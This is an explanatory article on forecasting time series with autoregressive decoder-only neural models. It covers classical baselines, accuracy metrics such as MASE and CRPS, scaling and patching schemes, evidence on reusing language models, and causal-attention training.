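# Forecasting time series with autoregressive, decoder-only models: how they work and how reliable they are

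## Forecasting as next-step prediction

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive times, and forecasting it means predicting the values that come next. Shops forecast sales to decide how much to stock, and grid operators forecast electricity demand to schedule power stations. For most of the field's history, forecasters fitted a small statistical model to each series separately. Since 2023, many have turned to large neural networks that are trained once on many series from different fields and can then forecast series that were not in their training data. Several of these networks use the same design as language models such as GPT-3. They are decoder-only, which means that the computation at each position in the sequence uses only that position and earlier ones. In their original form they are also autoregressive: they predict the next stretch of values, then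 use those predictions as input to forecast further ahead.

### Context, origin and horizon

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) tests a forecasting model of the same name on hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, which is a good running example. The hourly values $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ are averages of the market operator's five-minute figures. The last observed hour, $T$, is the *forecast origin*. The observed values that the model reads are its *context*, which in one set of runs was the latest 512 hours, about three weeks. The *horizon* is the number of future steps to predict, here $H = 24$, so the model predicts $\hat y_{T+1}, \dots, \hat y_{T+24}$. Moving the origin forward one day at a time, from 31 October to 31 December 2024, gave 62 forecasts to compare with actual demand.

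Demand also depends on things outside the series, above all the weather. Forecasters call a related series such as temperature a *covariate*. In the Victorian test, the models that accept covariates received the actual temperature for the day they were forecasting. A grid operator would have only a weather forecast, so those models' errors would probably be slightly larger in practice.

### Autoregression and its classical relatives

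The simplest way to turn the past into a forecast is to regress the series on itself. An autoregressive model of order $p$, or AR($p$), has the form

$$y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i \, y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where the sum runs over the $p$ values just before step $t$, $c$ and the weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$ are constants that the forecaster estimates from past data, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise that no past value helps to predict. It is ordinary multiple regression with lagged values of the series as the predictors, as the chapter on *Autoregressive models* in Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* puts it. For hourly demand, an order of 24 or more brings in the same hour of the previous day.

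In an AR(1) model with $c = 1$ and $\phi_1 = 0.8$, if demand at the origin is 6 gigawatts, the forecast for the next hour is $1 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5.8$. The forecast for the hour after that depends on the next hour's demand, which has not been observed yet, so the model uses the forecast instead and gets $1 + 0.8 \times 5.8 = 5.64$. As this step is repeated, the forecasts approach 5, the long-run average implied by the two constants. Modern forecasters replace the weighted sum with a neural network that has hundreds of millions of parameters, but autoregressive ones still use each forecast as an input to the next.

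ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, adds two things. "Integrated" means that the model works on the changes from one step to the next instead of the raw values, which takes out a trend. "Moving average" means that the model also uses its own recent errors: if it came out too low an hour ago, part of that miss enters the next forecast. With one term of each kind, the model is

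$$\Delta y_t = c + \phi_1 \Delta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}.$$

Seasonal versions apply the same operations to values one day or one year apart.

Exponential smoothing starts from a different idea, a weighted average of the past in which the weights shrink the further back one goes. Its basic form updates a single running forecast:

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1 - \alpha) f_t .$$

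With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest observation gets a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, trace the method to 1944, when Robert G. Brown used it in a mechanical device for locating submarines. Later versions track a trend and a seasonal pattern as well as the level, and the whole family is called ETS, for error, trend and seasonality. The basic form above is also an ARIMA model with one difference and one moving-average term, where $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$. Petropoulos and colleagues still call exponential smoothing a tough benchmark and note that simple methods overfit less than complex ones.

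### From one model per series to one model for all

ARIMA and exponential smoothing are *local* methods, which means the forecaster estimates a few parameters for each series separately and uses nothing learned from the other series. This works well for ten long series but poorly for a retailer with a million products, especially when half of them are new and have only a month of sales history.

*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), from Amazon, described a *global* alternative, which trains one recurrent network on all the series in a dataset together. A recurrent network processes a series step by step while carrying a memory forward. At each step, DeepAR's network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for the next value, such as a mean and a standard deviation, and training adjusts one shared set of weights to make the observed values as probable as possible.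 The model can then use patterns learned from similar products to forecast a product with almost no sales history. But DeepAR still had to be retrained for each new dataset.

With pretrained models, the user supplies a context and receives a forecast without fitting the model first. In October 2023, *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues) presented Google's TimesFM, a network of 200 million parameters trained on roughly 100 billion time points, mostly Wikipedia page views and Google search trends, with synthetic series added. Amazon's Chronos followed in March 2024. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues) defined *zero-shot forecasting* as forecasting series from datasets that the model never encountered in training. A model pretrained on many series to forecast in this way is a *time series foundation model*. By 2025, the Python edition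 of the standard textbook had a chapter on such models, as the International Institute of Forecasters announced in *Forecasting: Principles and Practice, the Pythonic Way*. In 2026, *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues) described pretraining followed by zero-shot use as the state of the art.

### Where the analogy with language holds, and where it fails

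A language model estimates the probability of the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole continuation is then a product of next-step probabilities, and the same identity holds for numbers:

$$p(y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+H} \mid y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} p(y_{T+h} \mid y_1, \dots, y_{T+h-1}).$$

The joint distribution of a sequence is exactly the product of each step's distribution given the steps before it, whether the steps are words or megawatt readings. A perfect next-step model would therefore also be a perfect model of the next thousand steps. Real models make errors at each step, and how much these errors reduce accuracy over a long horizon has to be measured.

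Because of this similarity, Ansari and colleagues asked whether good language models shouldn't "just work" on time series. They built Chronos by changing existing language-model designs as little as possible. Some changes were necessary because numbers differ from words in ways that matter for the network.

A language model can assign a probability to every token in its finite vocabulary, but time series values are continuous, so the designer must choose another form of output. Chronos sorts values into a fixed set of bins, DeepAR produces the parameters of a distribution, and t0 produces a few quantiles. The distance between a forecast and the outcome also matters. If demand is 5,812 megawatts, a forecast of 5,800 is nearly right, but the usual training loss for language models treats all wrong tokens alike.

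Electricity use in a household and in a state can follow the same daily rhythm, with an evening peak and a trough before dawn, at levels that differ by a factor of a million. Salinas and colleagues plotted the average weekly sales of products on Amazon and found roughly a power law spanning several orders of magnitude. Such wide ranges are a problem for neural networks, whose internal units respond usefully only to a limited range of inputs. Salinas and colleagues therefore divided each series by its average before feeding it to the network and multiplied the output by that average afterwards. Nearly every later model does something similar. Language models don't need this step, because words have no numerical scale.

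Time series also have no shared vocabulary. A language model can rely on the word "fever" meaning about the same thing in every document, but the number 40 can be a fever in one series and a slow day's sales in another. Das and colleagues say that time series have no well-defined vocabulary or grammar, and *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) locates the meaning in dependencies across time instead of in discrete units. The closest thing to a token is a patch, a block of consecutive time steps that the model treats as one unit, but even a patch holds continuous values. In June 2026, Zhang, Qi and colleagues wrote in *Time Series as Language* that the adaptation of next-token prediction to time series "remains open", though they were introducing their own tokenizer and had some reason to stress the gap. This is a fair description of the representation, which model builders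 still disagree about, but it is too pessimistic about whether next-step prediction works on numbers, since DeepAR was already doing it in 2017.

The last difference is how success is judged. Many different continuations can be good enough for a chatbot, but a forecast is judged against what actually happens. People who act on a forecast also usually want to know how far off it might be.

### Scoring a point forecast

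The natural yardstick for a forecast is the average size of its errors, the mean absolute error. The natural opponent is the *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from one seasonal period earlier. If the season lasts $m$ steps, then

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m} \qquad \text{for } h \le m ,$$

and over longer horizons the forecast goes on repeating the last observed season. For hourly demand with $m = 24$, tomorrow at 6 p.m. will be like today at 6 p.m.

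On the Victorian series, this rule missed by 615 megawatts on average in the last two months of 2024. Over almost the same weeks of 2014, it missed by 331. An error of 400 megawatts would thus be good in one year and poor in the other, and comparing it with an error in degrees or dollars is hopeless. Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed a way round this in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). Dividing each error by the benchmark's error at the same step does not work well, because the benchmark is sometimes almost exactly right and the ratio explodes; in their analysis such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance. They divided instead by the benchmark's *average* error over the past data. The result is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

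$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left| y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h} \right|}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} \left| y_t - y_{t-m} \right|} .$$

The numerator is the forecast's mean absolute error, and the denominator is the mean absolute error of the seasonal naive rule on the observed history. The ratio has no units, and lower values are better.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose demand is recorded in four six-hour blocks a day, so $m = 4$, and the history is two days long. The figures are invented and are in gigawatts.

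| Block | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3, forecast | Day 3, outcome | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Morning | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Afternoon | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Evening | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The four errors average 0.2. From day 1 to day 2, demand changed by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so the seasonal naive rule had an average error of 0.4 on the history. The MASE is $0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5$.

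MASE divides by the seasonal naive forecast's error on past data, which may have been harder or easier to predict than day 3, so the model's MASE of 0.5 does not mean that it had half the error of the seasonal naive forecast on that day. The seasonal naive forecast would have repeated day 2 and missed by 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, an average of 0.3, which gives it a MASE of 0.75. The model's average error was two thirds of the seasonal naive forecast's. Some benchmarks therefore divide a model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same task, so that a value of 1 means a tie.

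### Scoring a forecast with uncertainty

A *quantile forecast* at level $q$ is a value that the outcome should fall below with frequency $q$. Someone who buys enough stock to cover the 0.9 quantile of demand expects to run short one time in ten. Mean absolute error is no use for judging such a number, because a good 0.9 quantile is supposed to be too high most of the time. The *pinball loss* charges the two kinds of miss at different rates. With $u = y - \hat y^{q}$, the outcome minus the quantile forecast,

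$$\rho_q(u) = u \left( q - \mathbf{1}\{u < 0\} \right) = \begin{cases} q\,u & \text{if the outcome is above the forecast,} \\ (1-q)\,|u| & \text{if it is below.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model also gave a 0.9 quantile of 7.2 for the afternoon of day 3. The outcome was 7.3, which is 0.1 above that quantile, so the loss is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. If demand had been 7.1, which is 0.1 below the quantile, the loss would have been $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.

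Minimizing the loss gives the right quantile because of the nine-to-one ratio. If the forecast is raised slightly, the loss falls at rate $q$ when the outcome is above it and rises at rate $1-q$ when the outcome is below it. On average, these effects cancel when the outcome falls below the forecast with probability $q$, so the expected loss is lowest there. At $q = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

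To score a whole distribution, forecasters most often use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecast assigns to an outcome of $x$ or less. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\} \right)^2 dx = \int_0^1 2\,\rho_q\!\left( y - F^{-1}(q) \right) dq .$$

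The first integral adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and that of a perfect forecast, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $y$. The second gives the same value by averaging twice the pinball loss over all quantile levels. When the forecast is a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it extends absolute error to distributions.

In practice, people compute the second form, approximating the integral with an average over a few quantile levels. Suppose the forecast quantiles for the afternoon block at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 6.6, 6.9 and 7.2 gigawatts. Their pinball losses against the observed 7.3 are 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09, and doubling and averaging these gives a score of 0.24 gigawatts. A point forecast of 6.9 would have scored 0.4. Benchmarks commonly use the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and divide the score by the average magnitude of the series to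 remove the units.

The CRPS is also *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution she believes (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Both overstating confidence and hedging worsen the expected score. The nine-level version keeps only part of this property. It penalises wrong values at the nine levels, but two forecasts that agree there score the same however much they differ beyond the outermost levels. A model can therefore score well with a poor estimate of the peak that comes one hour in a hundred.

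## Turning a series into tokens

A transformer, the kind of network used in both language models and most time series foundation models, works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token. A series of megawatt readings must therefore be converted into vectors first. The model from the Victorian test, t0, turns 512 hourly readings into 16 vectors. It rescales the readings, compresses the extreme ones, cuts the series into blocks of 32 hours, and adds marks for position and for missing hours.

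### Scaling with past values only

Like most of its relatives, t0 subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. Both are running statistics, which use only the values up to and including the current one:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \mu_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} y_s, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} (y_s - \mu_t)^2 .$$

Using one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training window, though simpler, would leak information about the future. In training, a decoder forecasts from every position in the window at once, and each forecast is supposed to use only the values up to its position. Suppose a series hovers around 100 for the first half of the window and around 200 for the second half. The window's mean is 150 and its standard deviation about 50, so the first half scales to about −1. If the series had stayed near 100 throughout,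 the first half would have scaled to about 0. A network could detect the coming jump from the scaled first half alone. It would score well in training and then fail in use, where there are no future values to leak. With running statistics, the first half scales the same way in both cases.

The values to be predicted need scaling too. For a forecast from origin $T$, Meyer and colleagues scale every target with $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$, fixed at the origin, so the model must predict any change of level over the horizon. Their scaling of covariates with known future values can use the whole span, because a value such as tomorrow's temperature forecast is available today. A model that makes only one forecast per window, from the end of the context, can also use a single mean and standard deviation for the context, because all of it is in the past.

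### A spike before and after arcsinh

Standardizing still leaves very large numbers when a series has spikes. Many recent models therefore apply the inverse hyperbolic sine to the standardized value:

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}(z) = \ln\!\left(z + \sqrt{z^2 + 1}\right).$$

Near zero, $\operatorname{arcsinh}(z)$ is almost exactly $z$. When $|z|$ is large, it is close to $\ln(2|z|)$ with the sign of $z$, so it grows only logarithmically. Unlike a plain logarithm, it is defined for zero and negative numbers. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Toto 2.0* at the monitoring company Datadog, where a single request rate can range from tens to millions per second.

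Electricity prices spike far more than demand does, so they make a better example. In this invented series, the price averages 80 dollars per megawatt-hour over the first 99 hours, with a standard deviation of 20, then jumps to 2,080 in hour 100.

| Hour | Price | Running mean | Running standard deviation | Standardized | After arcsinh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
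| 100 | 2,080 | 100 | 200 | 9.90 | 2.99 |
| 101 | 100 | 100 | 199 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 102 | 60 | 99.6 | 198 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The spike enters the network as 2.99 instead of 9.90. This value would be far larger if the spike were excluded from the mean and standard deviation used to standardize it. With population statistics, a lone spike at step $n$ cannot standardize to more than $\sqrt{n-1}$, however high it is.

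In the rows after the spike, ordinary price movements remain flattened despite arcsinh. A price of 60 dollars would have been one standard deviation below the mean before the spike, but after it the value is −0.20. Arcsinh is applied after the division by the inflated standard deviation, so it cannot restore these movements. They regain their size only slowly, as more normal hours enter the statistics.

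If the origin is hour 99 and the spike lies in the horizon, the spike no longer softens its own scaling. The target is $(2{,}080 - 80)/20 = 100$, which arcsinh turns into 5.30. To get a price back, the model inverts the transform:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \mu_T + \sigma_T \sinh(\tilde y_{T+h}),$$

where $\tilde y_{T+h}$ is the network's output. An output that is 0.1 too high at the spike gives about 2,290 dollars instead of 2,080. The same error near the mean is worth 2 dollars. Training in the compressed space treats these two misses as about equally bad, which keeps training stable but gives the network little reason to get the height of a spike right. Quantiles do survive the trip. Because arcsinh always increases, the median of the compressed values maps back to the median of the prices, which is not true of a mean.

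### Embedding, position and gaps

t0 splits the 512 scaled values into 16 patches of 32 hours. For each patch, it combines three lists of 32 numbers: the scaled values, a time index that runs from 0 to 31/32, and a mask that marks which hours have a real observation. A small network turns these 96 numbers into one vector, the patch's *embedding*, with the width that the transformer expects. t0 then adds a learned vector to the embedding for the role of the series, which can be a target, a covariate known only up to the origin, or a covariate with known future values.

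The network must receive some number for a missing hour, and models usually fill in zero. After scaling, an exactly average hour is also zero, so the network needs the mask to distinguish the two. Models also leave missing hours out of the running statistics and the training loss.

Masking also handles contexts that do not divide evenly into patches. A context of 500 hours fills 15 patches and part of another, so the model pads it with 12 zeros and masks them. For TimesFM, Das and colleagues masked a random number of values, from 0 to 31, at the start of each training series. Because the model forecasts after every patch, this exposed it to every context length from one step to the maximum.

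Attention, the operation through which one token's vector takes in information from others, does not by itself account for the order of tokens. The original TimesFM adds to each embedding a vector that encodes the patch's position. t0 instead rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with the patch number, so the comparison depends on how far apart two patches are. It also gives distant patches less weight, which keeps attention stable on contexts longer than those in training.

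t0 receives no timestamps and no statement that the data are hourly. It has to infer the daily cycle from the values, and the patch grid makes this a little awkward. A day has 24 hours and a patch has 32, so the evening peak falls at a different place in each patch and returns to the same place only every third patch, four days later.

### Lags, bins, digits and patches

Patches are now the usual choice, but earlier designs made tokens in other ways.

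Lag-Llama, released in 2023, makes one token per time step. Each token holds the current value and the values from certain earlier steps, called lags, such as the same hour yesterday and last week. The network gets seasonal information without having to attend that far back, but someone has to choose the lags, and the token sequence is as long as the series.

The first Chronos also used one token per step, the number of the bin containing the scaled value. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, used a similar scheme with 1,024 equal bins between −5 and 5 standard deviations. The bins are about 0.01 standard deviations wide, fine enough for most purposes. The limited range is a bigger problem, since the spike at 9.90 in the example has no bin of its own. Roger and colleagues also avoided the usual language-model loss, which penalizes a near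 miss as much as any other wrong token. They summed the bin probabilities into a cumulative distribution, read quantiles off it and trained on the pinball loss.

LLMTime, also from 2023, skips training. It writes the series as digits separated by commas, gives the string to a general language model such as GPT-3, and reads the forecast from the digits the model writes next. Sampling several continuations gives a range of outcomes. Das and colleagues report that TimesFM forecast much more accurately than LLMTime, even when LLMTime used far larger language models. An advantage of writing numbers as text, compared with the other schemes, is that the same input can include ordinary sentences.

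| Token | Example | Tokens for 512 hourly readings |
|---|---|---|
| One step plus lagged values | Lag-Llama | 512 |
| One binned value | first Chronos | 512 |
| One digit or comma | LLMTime | about 2,560, for four-digit readings |
| A patch of 32 steps | TimesFM, t0, Toto 2.0 | 16 |

Attention compares pairs of tokens, so going from 512 tokens to 16 cuts the number of comparisons about a thousandfold. This is the main reason patches became standard.

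### How long should a patch be?

Short patches keep fine detail but make the sequence longer, which takes more computation. Long patches reduce the computation, but the network must fit more time steps into a single vector. Datadog shortened its patches from 64 steps in Toto 1.0 to 32 in Toto 2.0 to capture more detail within each patch, even though this made attention slower. When a decoder feeds its predictions back as input, patch length also determines how many rounds of prediction a forecast takes. A 720-hour forecast takes 45 rounds with 16-hour patches and 6 with 128-hour patches.

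Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*. They trained two families of transformers from scratch for 100,000 steps on the same data, nine tenths of it synthetic. Each model had 20 layers and roughly 255 million parameters. They then scored the models on the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval, a standard forecasting benchmark.

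One family was causal decoders, which predict the next patch and feed the median prediction back in as input. The other was *encoder-only* models, in which every token can attend to every other. During training, the model learns to fill in hidden stretches of the series. To forecast, it treats the future as another hidden stretch and fills it in with a single pass.

For the encoders, shorter was better throughout. With a context of 2,048 steps, the four patch sizes divided the 97 tasks like this:

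| Patch size | Tasks won on MASE | Tasks won on CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57 | 64 |
| 16 | 22 | 15 |
| 32 | 8 | 11 |
| 64 | 10 | 7 |

The improvement gets expensive, though. Going from 16 to 8 doubled the training cost for a fairly modest gain.

The decoders behaved differently. Yehya and colleagues tested them with patches of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 steps, and overall error was lowest at 64 and rose on either side. The best size also depended on the horizon. On the 55 short-horizon tasks, 16-step patches most often had the lowest MASE and 64-step patches the lowest CRPS. On the medium and long horizons, with 21 tasks each, 128-step patches most often had the lowest error, on nine or ten of the 21. The overall optimum of 64 therefore depends partly on the mix of horizons in GIFT-Eval.

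The encoders, which had no feedback, did best with the shortest patches, while the decoders did better with longer patches as the horizon grew. Feeding predictions back may explain the difference, since longer patches mean fewer rounds. The experiment can't confirm this because Yehya and colleagues used the same patch size for input and output, so shortening the patch changed both the detail in the input and the number of rounds. TimesFM uses different sizes, reading 32 steps at a time and predicting 128. The encoders and decoders also differed in normalization and output layers, and the decoder had only one training run with 16-step patches and two with 32-step patches, against three for each larger size. The difference in training compute is clearer, with the best decoder needing about an eighth as much as the best encoder, though the encoder was more accurate.

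Most current models also use a single patch size for all series, even though sampling rates vary widely. Ten years of monthly sales are 120 values, fewer than four patches of 32. Moirai, a model from Salesforce, varied the patch size with the sampling rate, but separate small networks produce the tokens for different sizes, so those tokens may not be comparable. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Aware Pretraining of Time Series Foundation Models via Multi-Patch Token Alignment*, kept several sizes and added a training penalty that pulls their average embeddings together. They report an MASE on GIFT-Eval 8.3% better than competitive baselines. They also changed how they hide data during training, so not all of that gain can be credited to patch size.

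### Does it help to start from a language model?

Reusing a language model's decoder for forecasting is appealing because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. When the forecast uses only numbers, this gives the model a head start in training but improves final accuracy unevenly. It matters much more when the forecast depends on written information.

In 2024, the case for reusing language models to forecast time series looked weak. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three popular methods, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, that passed patches of a series through GPT-2 or LLaMA. They built three simplified versions of each method: one without the language model, one that replaced it with a single attention layer, and one that replaced it with a single small transformer block. Across 13 datasets and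 two error measures, a simplified version was the most accurate in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

These counts overstate the case a little. Each original method was compared with three alternatives, so if the language model made no difference, the original would be best in only about a quarter of the comparisons, or six or seven of 26. OneFitsAll was best in seven, which is consistent with its language model adding nothing. Only Time-LLM looks worse with a language model than without one. It also took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, while its simplified versions took about two. In a separate test on CALF, Tan and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained from scratch. This version did best in 8 of 16 comparisons, while the pretrained and fine-tuned original did best in 3.

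All of this came from training and testing on one fairly small dataset at a time. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) argues that such tests cannot show what a frozen language model can do, because the small trainable layers around it learn from too little data.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, trained models on 55 datasets together and tested them on 7 unseen ones. They either froze GPT-2 and translated patches into vectors close to its word embeddings, or fine-tuned all of GPT-2. The table gives the mean squared error on the unseen datasets, averaged over horizons from 96 to 720 steps. The important comparisons are frozen GPT-2 against no language model, and fine-tuned GPT-2 against the same network trained from random weights.

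| Unseen dataset | Frozen GPT-2 | Same design, no language model | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Same network, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 1.015 | 1.447 | 0.963 | 1.324 |
| Solar | 0.228 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.297 |
| AQShunyi | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| CzenLan | 0.274 | 0.311 | 0.288 | 0.301 |
| ZafNoo | 0.547 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.574 |
| NASDAQ | 0.735 | 1.854 | 0.749 | 0.793 |
| PEMS | 0.256 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.266 |

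Pretraining helped on six of seven datasets in the frozen design and on five of seven in the fine-tuned one. Several of the gains were small. The gains on wind power were large in both designs, but the very large gain on NASDAQ in the frozen design nearly disappeared when the whole network was trainable. On datasets that were also in training, the benefit was less consistent, and Qiu and colleagues found it mostly in series whose behavior changed over time.

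Roger and colleagues trained one forecaster from the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and another with the same architecture from random weights. The second needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same CRPS, but eventually became competitive. This suggests that pretraining on text substitutes for time series data the model has not seen. If so, the gains Qiu and colleagues found would probably shrink with more data, since they trained on 8 billion observations, less than a tenth of TimesFM's original corpus. Such substitution would also explain why TimesFM, t0 and Toto 2.0 can do without pretraining on text.

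Knowledge of the world does not seem to be what transfers, since better language models mostly don't make better forecasters. In *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), error rose as larger and newer language models replaced GPT-2. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) finds that pretrained weights beat random ones, but that a model's skill at language does not predict how well its weights transfer. Qiu and colleagues saw no consistent gain from replacing GPT-2 with Qwen-3.

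Roger and colleagues think the useful part is a general ability to handle repetition, trends and cycles. As evidence, they ran Wikipedia passages through the unmodified Qwen network and fitted one linear map from its internal states to numbers. The resulting curves resembled 686 different real time series, compared with 54 when the network's weights were random. This is suggestive, but producing curves that resemble real series doesn't show that the network can forecast them.

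The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) still describes the evidence as mixed. It recommends a comparison that changes only the language model and keeps datasets, horizons, preprocessing and tuning effort fixed.

The strongest forecaster built on a language model so far does not meet that standard either, but its parts can be examined separately. Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*, kept Qwen3.6-27B frozen and trained small add-on modules for different jobs. The system ranks third on GIFT-Eval. Its numerical forecast starts with thirteen existing forecasting models. A separate program weights and combines their predictions, and Qwen then shifts the combined forecast up or down by a limited amount. Across the 97 tasks, the combined forecast had an average rank of 20.66 (lower is better) before Qwen's edits and 19.99 after them.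 TimesFM-3, the best single forecasting model in the paper's comparison, had 29.2. Nearly all of the system's advantage in numerical forecasting therefore comes from models trained on time series. Even the small gain after Qwen's edits may come from having an extra editing step rather than from the language model, since the main comparison is with no editor, not with a small network trained for the same job.

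By contrast, the system had a much lower error than the combined numerical forecast on Context is Key, a benchmark of 355 forecasting problems in which a written note contains essential information, such as a planned intervention. It scored 0.115, against 0.292 for the numerical forecast, which had no access to the text. Qwen with a prompt and no further training scored 0.151. For these problems, the system writes its forecast as text, one timestamp and value after another, and samples 25 versions. This is so slow that Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues left the text-writing module out of the GIFT-Eval benchmark. They projected that its 371,330 forecasts would take more than 1,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor.

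## How a causal decoder is trained and run

A stack of attention layers turns the 16 patch vectors of the Victorian example into a forecast. In these layers, each patch can draw only on itself and earlier patches, which affects both training and forecasting.

### Causal attention

An attention layer computes three vectors from each patch's vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of patch $i$ with the key of every patch $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

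$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j , \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}\right)} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Attention is causal because the sums stop at $i$. After each attention step, a small network transforms every patch's vector separately. Toto 1.0, Datadog's earlier model, stacks 12 such layers and t0 stacks 24, although some of them exchange information between related series rather than across time.

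No layer passes information from a later patch to an earlier one, so the final vector for patch $j$, written $o_j$, depends only on patches 1 to $j$. Correcting the reading for hour 400, which lies in patch 13, changes the final vectors for patches 13 to 16 but not the first 12. The vector $o_{12}$ is the same as if the series had ended at hour 384. One run over 512 hours therefore gives 16 summaries of the past, each from a different forecast origin.

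This works only if the scaling is causal too. One solution is to scale with running statistics. The original TimesFM instead scaled the whole context with the mean and standard deviation of its first patch. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Toto 1.0, argues that this method can be ineffective for series whose level and spread change a lot, as they often do in server metrics.

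### A forecast from every position

During training, the network forecasts from all these origins at once. Let $p$ be the length of an input patch, $h$ the number of steps that the network predicts from each position, and $g$ the output head, the final part of the network, which converts $o_j$ into a forecast. The loss for a series of $N$ patches is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\left( \hat y_{pj+1:pj+h},\; y_{pj+1:pj+h} \right), \qquad \hat y_{pj+1:pj+h} = g(o_j) ,$$

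where $\ell$ can be the squared error, the pinball loss or the negative logarithm of a probability. In plain next-patch training, $h = p$. A window of 16 patches then contains 15 origins with a complete target after them, and each target has 32 hours, so one run produces 480 scored predictions. These are worth less than 480 predictions from unrelated series, because the 15 forecasts share most of their history.

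When the network forecasts patch 10 during training, its input includes the true values of patch 9, however badly it forecast them. This is *teacher forcing*. It makes training fast because no position needs the forecast from another, so the computer can process all positions in parallel. In use, there are no true values after the origin, so a model that forecasts in several rounds has to use its own predictions as input, which it never did in training. This mismatch can reduce accuracy over long horizons.

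When each patch holds a single step and the head gives a full probability distribution, the teacher-forcing loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the next-step probabilities. By the product formula that also underlies language models, this sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole series, so minimizing the loss makes the training series as probable as possible. The correspondence is looser with longer patches, because most forecasters score each step of a patch separately, and the loss therefore doesn't train the network to learn how the steps within a patch vary together.

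### What the head puts out

The simplest head outputs one number per time step. The original TimesFM used this kind of head and was trained on squared error, so its forecast is an estimate of the mean. Das and colleagues left uncertainty to later work. Models that estimate uncertainty have used three main kinds of head.

A *parametric* head, such as DeepAR's, returns the parameters of a probability distribution. Toto 1.0 uses a weighted mixture of 24 Student-t distributions for every time step:

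$$p(y_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{24} \pi_k \, \mathcal{T}(y_t \mid \mu_k, \tau_k, \nu_k) .$$

A Student-t distribution is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Each component of the mixture has a weight $\pi_k$, a center $\mu_k$, a scale $\tau_k$ and a parameter $\nu_k$ that sets how heavy the tails are, so with 24 components the head outputs 96 numbers per step. A mixture can have several peaks, so it can represent the load on a server that is usually either idle or busy. Cohen and colleagues first tried mixtures of normal distributions, but extreme outliers made training numerically unstable.

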